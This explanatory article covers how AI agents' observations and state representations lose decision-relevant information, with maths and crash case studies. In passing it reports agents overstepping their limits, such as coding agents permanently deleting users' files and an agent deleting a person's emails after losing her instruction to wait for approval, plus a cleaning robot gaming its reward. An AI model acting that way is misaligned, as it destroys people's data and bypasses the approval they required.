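# What an AI Agent Should Observe: Designing Observations and State Representations that Preserve What Decisions Depend On

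## What does an AI agent observe, and what does it mean to recover a value from that?

An AI agent is a computer program that repeatedly acts on an environment and receives information back from it. Examples include a tutoring system that picks a student's next exercise, the software that controls a warehouse robot, and a language model told to tidy up an office worker's inbox. An agent chooses its actions based on what it receives through sensors, logs or text, which is nearly always less than the whole situation. Designers decide much of what it receives, and their choice limits how well it can perform, because training cannot teach a program to respond to a difference that never appears in its input.

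### The agent loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes roughly the following loop. At step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next and how good the outcome is. The agent receives part of that state, possibly with noise, as an observation oₜ. It uses the observation to update an internal summary zₜ, its state representation. A rule called the policy, π, then uses the summary to pick an action, aₜ = π(zₜ). The action changes the state and produces a reward rₜ, a number that scores the result. Then the next step begins.

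Textbooks often start with the simpler case in which the agent observes the state itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first draws the loop this way, then adds that real systems often do not observe the state. Chess fits the simple case almost perfectly, but in poker the state includes the other players' cards, which the agent cannot see. Poker is therefore partially observable, meaning that observations do not determine the state. An agent in that position can do better by using its history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), as a card player does by remembering the discards. Its state representation is whatever it keeps of that history.

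One more definition does a lot of work later. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E means the average over chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q, assuming the agent acts well afterward. Information matters to a decision when it bears on how the Qs of the available actions compare.

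Language-model agents fit this scheme with some adjustment. The model chooses its next action based on its context, which is all the text and images in its input. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the whole context as the observation and one complete output of the model as the action, while the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) adds external tools and a memory with its own update rule. For tracing lost information, it is more useful to treat only the newest tool result or user message as the observation. The context, which also includes whatever the surrounding software kept from earlier steps, then serves as the state representation.

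### Two senses of "value"

The word "value" is ambiguous here. It can mean the amount of some quantity, such as one for the number of files in a folder or 20 degrees for the tilt of a mug. It can also mean something people care about, such as not getting hurt or keeping the family photographs.

The second kind affects an agent's decisions only through the first. A sensor can detect that someone is in the path of the robot's arm, but not that injury is bad. Similarly, a file system can show whether another copy of a document exists. If the reward depends on such a quantity, the action values do too.

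In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot carrying a cup of coffee. The person watching may care about efficient movement, the angle of the mug and its distance from their belongings. If the robot's representation leaves out that distance, no amount of teaching will enable it to respect the person's preference about it. They also cite the standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so it dumps dust and sweeps it up again. Its representation included the amount of dust collected but not the dust added to the floor.

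*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including some in which agents destroyed irreplaceable personal documents. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, total or partial. People probably report permanent losses more readily than reversible ones, so that share is a poor guide to how often deletions go wrong. Still, the reports show how much can depend on whether another copy exists, which a delete command does not check.

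### Decision-relevant values, recovery and aliasing

A decision-relevant value is the value of any quantity that can change which action is best. For example, rain can change whether someone should take an umbrella, but the color of their front door cannot.

A value is recoverable if some calculation on the agent's history yields it, exactly or with a stated error. A bus passenger who boarded at a known stop and has counted stops since can say exactly which one comes next. A camper who lifts a gas canister can tell how full it is to within perhaps a quarter. Control theory, the engineering of steering physical systems, defines the exact case precisely. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) calls a quantity functionally observable when two different values of it can never produce the same measurement signal. The rest of the state may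 stay unknown. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) gives fault indicators and performance variables as typical examples, and also treats a weaker property, detectability, under which the estimate converges on the true value over time. It also covers unmeasured disturbances, which can change the state while every measured output stays at zero, so the system appears to be at rest.

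For learned representations, Bobu and colleagues define recovery as a mapping f that takes the robot's representation close to the human's in every situation, and they measure the error as squared distance. How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. An error of ten centimeters matters far more when a robot is handing someone a knife than when it is crossing a lobby.

Aliasing occurs when two states that require different actions look the same to the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) give the example of an office agent that, on its way to the printer, may end up in either of two places that it observes as "hall" but that require different moves. A policy that uses only the current observation has to treat both places alike.

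Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, puts a price on this. Take all the histories that end in the same representation and call the group an aliasing cell. With two histories in the cell, two possible actions and a loss of 1 for picking the wrong one, the unavoidable extra loss is

m · min(p, 1 − p)

where m is the probability of landing in the cell and p is the probability, once there, that the history is the first of the two. Suppose the agent reaches "hall" on 40% of its trips and the two places are equally likely. It then makes a wrong move there on at least 20% of all trips. If one place accounts for 95% of the cases, the figure falls to 2%. A cell whose members share a best action costs nothing, so an agent can throw away a great deal without harm.

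The same thing happens to language models. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents handle requests such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, using a search tool that returned only the first match. They prove that if every lookup available to the agent returns the same result whether one record fits or two, the agent must act without asking equally often in both cases. In their experiments with 36 earlier models, agents acted without asking in 80% of runs when one record matched and 79% when two did. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, are more capable but did no better, acting without asking in 93 to 100% of runs with two matches.

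### Three places where information gets lost

Murphy's fuller account of the loop splits the path from the world to the agent's summary into separate functions. Slightly simplified:

- oₜ = O(sₜ), where O is the sensing
- eₜ = E(oₜ), where E encodes the raw observation in a more compact form
- zₜ = U(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, eₜ), where U updates the running summary

A decision-relevant value can disappear at any of the three.

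The information a decision depends on may never enter the observation O. *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019) considers a tutoring system whose designer can log students' answers alone or add a webcam to detect frustration. With answers alone, a student who is coasting and one who is about to quit can leave identical logs. If they need different exercises next, this is aliasing, and no later processing of the log can tell the two students apart.

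Encoding can drop a value that the sensors picked up. For example, an interface from the payment company Stripe reports whether a list of customers continues beyond the records shown, but Zhao and colleagues found that a tool wrapping this interface for agents discards that flag. Learned encoders can also drop values, in a way that is harder to spot. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) suggests that because policy-gradient training adjusts a network through the actions it outputs, two situations with the same best action may end up with nearly the same internal representation. This becomes a problem when a later choice depends on the difference between them.

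The agent may also have had the information and lost it at U. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the agent OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails without her consent. By her account, the agent had summarized its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 28 also involve instructions that dropped out when software compacted a long session.

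An experiment with software-engineering agents gives some idea of how encoding losses and forgetting compare. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of the agents' working record, either before the model had received the text or after a delay. In one comparison at a 25% deletion rate, an agent called Mini-SWE-agent solved 69 tasks with the delay and 31 without it, so losing text did much less harm after the model had worked from it.

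The right fix depends on where the information was lost. Detecting frustration that no sensor registered might require a webcam rather than a longer memory, but a webcam would not restore a lost instruction. The agent's behavior may not reveal the loss. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's at points sampled from real runs. GPT-5.6-Sol still issued ordinary actions in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated web shop, though only 36.7% in a science-lab environment.

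### Present, recoverable in practice, used

Even if the information survives all three steps, the agent may be unable to extract it. A date of birth determines the day of the week on which someone was born, but few people can work it out in their heads. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information so that the amount a signal contains depends on the receiver's computing power. Under this definition, unlike in classical information theory, processing a signal can add information about its source. A designer who computes the weekday in advance and supplies it as an extra field therefore adds information for an agent that could not work it out.

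Bobu and colleagues make the same point about robots that learn straight from raw observations. The full camera feed may contain everything a person cares about, but a robot could need an impractical amount of human teaching to learn to extract it reliably. They count recovery as easy if a linear formula is enough.

Even a value that is easy to extract may have no effect on what the agent does. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. They had three open-weight models navigate a 5×5 grid maze while observing only the four neighboring cells. They trained a probe to estimate the distance to the goal after each possible move, based only on the map revealed so far. In 34 to 58% of states, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse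 happened in under 2%. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40 to 44% and 8 to 13%, respectively.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows information is available in a model, but not whether the model's behavior draws on it. Luo and colleagues therefore also edited the models' activations. Pushing activations along the probe's own direction had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A different edit, learned from how activations naturally shift when action values differ, raised the smallest model's success in the maze from 14% to 30%. So at least part of the shortfall came from failing to use available information. All three models are small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to stronger ones.

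Zhao and colleagues also tested a search that showed one reservation but added a field saying that two matched. The earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search listed both records, although most of them could report the count correctly when asked separately. The newest models opened the second record every time and never went ahead, yet they almost always went ahead when the search returned only the first match. They used information that the earlier models often failed to act on, but did no better when that information was missing from the observation, which is a good reason to check first whether it is present.

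### What a designer can change

| Option | What it supplies | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | New measurements of the environment | Values never sensed |
| Logs | A record of events and actions kept outside the agent | Forgetting; events from before the agent started |
| Computed features | Quantities worked out in advance, such as a count of matching records | Values present but hard to extract |
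| Memory | Earlier observations, raw or summarized | Forgetting |
| Retrieved context | Documents or records fetched when a step needs them | Forgetting; facts never loaded |
| Questions to people | Facts and preferences that only a person holds | Values no sensor or record contains |
| Information used only in training | Extra data for the learning process | Poor learning from what the agent already receives |

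The simplest form of memory, which Murphy calls frame stacking, gives the policy only the last few observations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from step to step, as the common alternative. An agent can also ask the user a question, but Zhao and colleagues found that this helps only when the answer can distinguish between the candidate records.

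The last row differs from the others because the deployed agent never receives the information. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) has an example with two dark rooms, one holding a treasure and the other a tiger. Inside, the agent observes only darkness, and it stays locked in whatever it does. A learning process that also receives only "dark" gives both rooms the same estimate of how well the agent is doing. If the process has access to the true room during training, it can score each case correctly and teach the agent more reliably which door to open. The paper calls giving both rooms one estimate aliasing too, which is a looser use of the word because no action inside either room is better than another. If the rooms did require different actions, an agent that remembered only the darkness would still have to treat them alike, however much information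 the training process had.

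## How much must an agent observe to decide well?

In principle, an agent only needs to observe enough to tell apart the situations in which it should act differently. But sensors make mistakes, and information that is useless for the current step can matter to a choice several steps later.

### What a backup flag is worth

Suppose an agent manages a server that has slowed down. Restarting the server is worth 10 if no backup is running and −100 if one is, because the restart would ruin the backup. Waiting is worth 0. A backup is running 20% of the time.

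If the agent has no information about the backup, restarting yields on average

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

so it should wait and take the 0. Now add a flag that always shows correctly whether a backup is running. The agent restarts in the 80% of cases when the flag is clear and waits in the rest, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The value of information is how much the expected result of the best decision rises when the agent observes one more thing. For this flag it is 8 − 0 = 8 per decision, before subtracting whatever the flag costs.

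Real flags are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not a backup is running. The agent still restarts when the flag is clear. It restarts correctly in 72% of all cases (0.8 × 0.9) and ruins a backup in 2% (0.2 × 0.1). The average is therefore 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2, so the errors remove about a third of the flag's value.

For a flag with accuracy q, the average result of following it is

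8q − 20(1 − q) = 28q − 20

This is positive only if q is above 20/28, or about 71%. With a less accurate flag, the agent should always wait, so the flag has no value to the agent. (A flag that was wrong more than 71% of the time would be useful, because the agent could do the opposite.) A 70% accurate flag still carries some information, since a clear reading lowers the chance of a backup from 20% to 9.7%. But restarting is better than waiting only when that chance is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, so the reading never changes what the agent should do.

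Overall accuracy can also mislead. A broken flag that always shows "clear" is right 80% of the time but useless. Missed backups also do more harm here than false alarms. Each percentage point of missed backups adds 0.2 to the average loss, compared with 0.08 for each percentage point of false alarms. A designer who can adjust the sensor should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one missed backup.

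All of this assumes that the agent's reward includes a penalty for ruining a backup. A better sensor cannot make up for a reward that leaves out what the sensor measures. Suppose the designer forgot about backups and gave the agent 10 for every restart. Restarting then has an action value of 10 and waiting has 0, whatever the flag shows, so the agent restarts every time and the real average result is −12. The server's owners would gain 8 per decision from an agent that used the flag properly, but the flag is worth 0 under the agent's own reward.

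### Testing for value with a diagram

Designers rarely have numbers this neat. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. The diagram has a node for each variable, including one for the decision and one or more for utility, the quantity the agent maximizes. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes, and the other arrows show causes. In the server example, arrows run from the backup to the flag, from the backup to the result, and from the decision to the result.

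To find out whether some variable X could be worth observing, the designer adds an arrow from X to the decision and then traces every path between X and the utility, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is closed if either of these holds:

- It runs through a variable that the agent already observes, or through the decision itself, and the arrows do not meet head to head there.
- It runs through a variable where two arrows do meet head to head, and the agent observes neither that variable nor anything downstream of it.

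If every path is closed, observing X cannot improve the decision, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. This condition is called d-separation. The test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since the agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

The backup flag connects to the result through the backup. The agent does not observe the backup directly, so the path is open and the flag may be worth having. If the agent could also check a perfectly reliable backup schedule, the path would close and the flag would add nothing. If the reward omits the backup, the arrow from the backup to the result disappears, which is why even a perfect flag changed nothing in that case.

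The rule about arrows meeting head to head is less intuitive. Suppose a faulty sensor can also raise the flag. Knowing whether the sensor is faulty tells an agent nothing about backups unless the agent also observes the flag. It then helps, because a raised flag from a faulty sensor is poor evidence of a backup. A designer who evaluates observations one at a time could therefore reject two that are valuable together.

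Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can do better. Whenever a path is open, X has value for some probabilities and payoffs, but those may not be the ones the designer faces. The test is therefore conclusive when it rules an observation out, but an observation that passes may still be worthless, as a 60% accurate backup flag is.

Whether something is worth observing depends on what else the agent observes. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. The paper assumes that race affects which high school a student attended, that the school affects the grade, and that gender has no effect. The school passes the test and gender fails. Race fails as long as the model observes the school, but would pass if the university removed the school from the inputs.

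The method covers a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It also requires the designer to know the causal relationships, and it works poorly when those relationships change over time.

### Belief states: summarizing a history

When an agent acts many times, the information it needs may be scattered through its history. Keeping the entire history is always enough, but Hutter (2009) points out in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can hardly learn anything from it, and that much shorter summaries are often enough. For moving objects, the agent needs only their positions at two successive moments, which together give the speed. For a series of independent trials of a drug, it needs only a count of each outcome.

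There is also a general recipe. A belief state is the probability of each possible state given the history:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

The agent updates these probabilities after every observation. With the 90% accurate flag, its belief that a backup is running starts at 20% and falls to 2.7% after one clear reading. A second clear reading lowers it to 0.3%, assuming that the flag's errors are independent and the backup neither starts nor stops in between. A clear reading and a raised one cancel out, leaving the belief at 20%. After ten readings there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many readings were clear.

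An agent that must decide now only needs to know whether the chance of a backup is above or below 9.1%. If it can take more readings first, it needs the actual probability, because the same reading could push one belief across the threshold but not another. How far an agent can compress its history therefore depends on the decisions it still has to make.

Belief states can be enormous, since 30 hidden yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations. Calculating them also requires a model of the environment, including how often backups run and how often the flag is wrong, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have that model.

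Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, work with a broader notion, the information state. This is any summary zₜ of the history that meets two conditions:

E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | zₜ, aₜ]

P(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

An agent provably loses nothing by planning with a summary of its history if the summary predicts both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. The belief state meets both conditions, but smaller summaries sometimes do too.

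One example is a machine that gradually wears out. The operator can keep running it, or pay to inspect it and then repair or replace it. A belief state would hold a probability for every level of wear, but two facts are enough: the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. An agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears.

Another example is an agent that receives observations late. It needs the last state it received and its actions since then, so its designer should have it record its actions. A third example is an environment with an irrelevant component, such as a television playing in the corner of a robot's camera view. If the television affects neither the rewards nor anything that influences them, the summary can omit it, even though the robot can then no longer predict what its camera will show next.

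### The ladder of abstractions

Belief states and information states compress histories. Related work assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and is about which states the agent could treat as one. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, grouped the existing schemes into five types, ordered from the most cautious to the most aggressive in merging states. Their companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarizes the results and considers both planning and Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts its estimates of the action values after each step.

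| Two states merge if they have the same | What merging throws away | Does planning with merged states find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards, and chances of moving to each merged group, for every action | Details that never affect reward | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | How those totals build up step by step | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values for every action | What would happen under worse policies | Yes | Yes |
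| Best action and its value | How much worse the other actions are | Yes | Yes, although the estimates may never settle if the agent's behavior keeps changing |
| Best action | How good or bad the situation is | Not always | Not always |

The last rule can fail even though it keeps exactly what the agent should do in each state. Suppose a traveler can take a free road to a hut with 1 coin in it or pay 5 coins for a ferry to a hut with 100. The best action in either hut is to pick up the money, so the rule merges the two huts into one state. A planner that weights the huts equally then values both at the average of 50.5 coins. The ferry appears to add a 5-coin fare with no benefit, so the planner takes the road and ends up with 1 coin instead of 95.

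The merged states could still represent the best policy, which is to take the ferry and then pick up the money, but the planner has lost the information it needed to find that policy. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that states that record only the best action are not enough for learning, even in simple MDPs. Merging states by their optimal action values is far safer. According to *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, it can work even if the merged states no longer form an MDP, provided that the solution is at least approximately a function of the merged states.

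Walsh and colleagues show how much the rules can differ on one small problem. An agent moves around a grid whose state also includes a color and a counter, each with its own button. The penalty for pressing the color button grows with the color's value, and the best policy never presses it. The agent must still keep the color to preserve all the optimal action values, because the color determines the penalty. Preserving just the best action and its value requires only the two grid coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires only one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate on a related grid gives a worse policy.

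*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the hierarchy to agents that work from histories. If a summary of the history predicts the next observation and reward, and the agent can update it step by step, it is also an information state. Every information state preserves the optimal action values, but neither implication holds in reverse.

An agent's training determines which kind of summary it learns. A recurrent network trained only to estimate action values needs to keep only the information those estimates require. If it is also trained to predict its own next summary, the ideal result is an information state, which Ni and colleagues prove can also predict rewards without being trained to. Training only to predict the next summary is useless, because a summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly.

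### What if merged states are only roughly alike?

Exact matches are rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, tried a random problem with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal action values. Finding exact matches also tends to require solving the problem first, which defeats the purpose. They therefore considered merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. If V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and V(s) is the same thing under the best policy for the merged problem, then

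V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps:

1. Merging averages together states that differ by up to ε. This distorts the estimates again at each future step, and with discounting the distortions add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may overrate the action it picks by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
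3. The agent can make this mistake at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that ε = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the agent's loss is 0.2/0.01 = 20. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the agent could never lose more than 10 and the bound is uninformative. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2,000 and the largest possible return is 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

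Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and the others give none. The agent can move either way or stay put, and it observes only one yes-or-no feature of its position. If it observes whether the number is even, it can act perfectly, with an average return of 9.5. If it observes whether the number is a multiple of 3, positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same and the average drops to 9.1. With γ = 0.9, which reproduces those figures, the optimal action values of these three positions differ by as much as 1.9. The bound therefore allows a loss of 380, but the agent loses at most 0.9 from any starting position.

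Abel and colleagues ran their experiments with γ = 0.95, where the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. On a 10 × 4 grid where the agent only ever needs to move up, they could merge 40 states into 10 without losing any performance. In a minefield task, performance stayed very close to optimal as ε rose. In a simulated taxi task, the agent kept its full performance up to an ε of about 0.025, but then its performance fell sharply. The taxi earns its reward only by delivering all its passengers, so the agent could earn nothing once merging removed information essential to the deliveries.

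Subramanian and colleagues derive a bound for summaries that only approximately meet their two conditions. If the reward prediction is off by at most ε and the predicted probabilities of the next summary are off by at most δ in total, the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ) + γδ · (range of rewards) / (1 − γ)²

This bound is tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) than an earlier one by Abel and colleagues for merging states with similar rewards and transitions. With ε and δ both 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it limits the loss to 1.1 out of a maximum return of 10 when γ = 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. When γ = 0.99, the limit is 101 out of a maximum of 100, so it guarantees nothing. Because ε and δ are prediction errors, a designer can train a network to reduce them without first knowing the optimal action values.

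Both formulas are more useful as guides to design, because neither can establish that an agent with a long horizon observes enough. Both imply that an agent that plans further ahead needs to distinguish states more finely. The first also suggests judging a feature by how much action values can differ between two states that the agent can't tell apart without it. Raman and colleagues base a feature-selection algorithm on this idea.

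### Rewards that depend on the past

So far, the reward has depended only on the current state and action. Such a reward is called Markov, and some ordinary requests do not fit it. Suppose an assistant should remind a customer about an appointment exactly once, either by email in the morning or by phone in the afternoon. Suppose also that the afternoon state does not include whether the email went out. The total reward for a day is then the morning's reward plus the discounted afternoon reward, which means that

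V(email only) + V(phone only) = V(neither) + V(both)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. It is therefore impossible for "email only" and "phone only" both to beat "neither" and "both". No choice of numbers expresses the request.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the general problem for three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Each includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in a given environment. They also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the same limits for tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

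In the reminder example, the designer can add one bit to the state to record whether a reminder has gone out, then reward a phone call if the bit is 0 and penalize it if the bit is 1. Letting the reward depend on the whole history would also work in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, there are over a million histories after 20 steps.

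A reward machine consists of a few numbered stages, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward that depends on the stage. For "collect the parcel, then deliver it," two or three stages are enough. The agent has to observe the stage or work it out from its history. Otherwise, the customer's door may look the same whether or not the agent has collected the parcel.

### When someone corrects the goal

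How much information an agent needs depends on its goal. Hutter gives the example of a robot with a camera. Tiny details of the image are irrelevant when the robot is driving a car, but they can distinguish an original from a copy when it is buying a painting. Only a representation that keeps everything is safe for every goal, and such a representation doesn't simplify anything.

Even the most cautious rule on the ladder is tied to a particular reward. In the grid problem, the counter affects neither the rewards nor the other variables, so every rule allows the agent to ignore it. If the reward later changes to require keeping the counter at 3, a representation that leaves out the counter will no longer be enough. A summary that predicts future observations is more robust, because it supports any new reward that depends only on those observations and the agent's actions. However, it must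 also keep track of things that don't matter for the current reward, such as the television in the corner.

In the server example, correcting the reward may not be enough to fix the agent. Suppose the agent trained with the reward that ignored backups. Its encoder learned to estimate action values that were the same whether the flag was up or down, so it may well have discarded the flag. If it did, and the owners later correct the reward to −100 but retrain only the policy, the best available policy is to wait every time. This improves the average result from −12 to 0, but a further gain of 8 requires retraining the encoder too. If nobody logged the flag, the owners have to collect new data first.

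## What has happened when deployed systems lost information they needed?

The server's owners might not learn that their agent had discarded the backup flag until a restart ruined a backup. Real losses of information also tend to go unnoticed until they cause damage. Some of the best records come from crashes of automated cars, because the cars log what their software detected and predicted in the seconds before impact.

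### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was running Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

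The sensors detected her in good time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, did so 0.4 seconds later. But the software lacked her direction of travel. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and its class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other". Whenever the class changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using the earlier positions. Without them, it could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

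| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
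| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

This is a loss at the update step, since the car had recorded several seconds of positions that it then ignored.

The software's assumptions about where objects were going were also a problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her classification had held steady long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It gave objects in a lane the goal of following that lane and had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. If Uber had kept the history but not changed those assumptions, the prediction might still have been wrong.

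The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car traveling at 44.7 mph needs about 42 meters to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. But 2.1 seconds before impact, the software still classified the woman as a bicycle staying in the next lane. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies, in case of a false alarm. The car was going 39 mph when it hit her.

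The NTSB named the operator, not the dropped history, as the probable cause. She was looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided her. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber itself. The newer software also classified her correctly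 as well as predicting her path correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping her earlier positions rather than from the other changes.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

In 2026, a software agent lost part of its history in a similar way. On March 26, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete older "thinking" from any session idle for more than an hour. Thinking is the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. According to Anthropic's engineering team, a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn instead of doing it once, and the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

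InfoQ (2026) describes an agent that kept working while remembering less and less about why it had chosen its current approach. Such an agent might, for example, return to a repair it had already rejected because it would break another part of the program.

The original change was meant to save time and money. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of a session's context for an hour so that each new message doesn't require processing everything again. Once the copy is gone, the next message requires processing the whole context. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that in a session with 900,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, a single message after a long break could use up a significant share of a customer's usage limit. Deleting old thinking shortens the context and makes the message cheaper. Anthropic had therefore chosen to give up some of the agent's history even without the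 bug.

It is hard to judge how much damage the bug did, because Anthropic had separately lowered the default amount of effort the model put into tasks and did not reverse that until April 7. For most of the period, either change could have caused the worse results that users noticed.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet.

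Cruise (2024) filed a technical analysis of the crash by the consulting firm Exponent with California's public utilities regulator. Its explanation of the second movement runs roughly as follows:

1. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the collision software looked up where nearby objects had been just before the impact.
2. The woman was so close to the car that lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane.
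3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.
4. A side impact called for pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal one would have called for an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on.

The car needed the information that a person was beneath it, but that information was lost at more than one stage. Lidar had a poor view of her, which is a sensing problem. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them, which is an encoding failure.

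*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also points out that the car had started tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and that one of its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of a pedestrian in those circumstances should not move again until a remote operator approves. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

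The system was wrong about where the woman was. Its changing classification of her mattered less than it had in Tempe, because the collision software responded to anything that wasn't a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that misclassifying her had not contributed to the second movement.

The car eventually stopped because of its wheel-speed sensors. Her body was resisting the car's motion and one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

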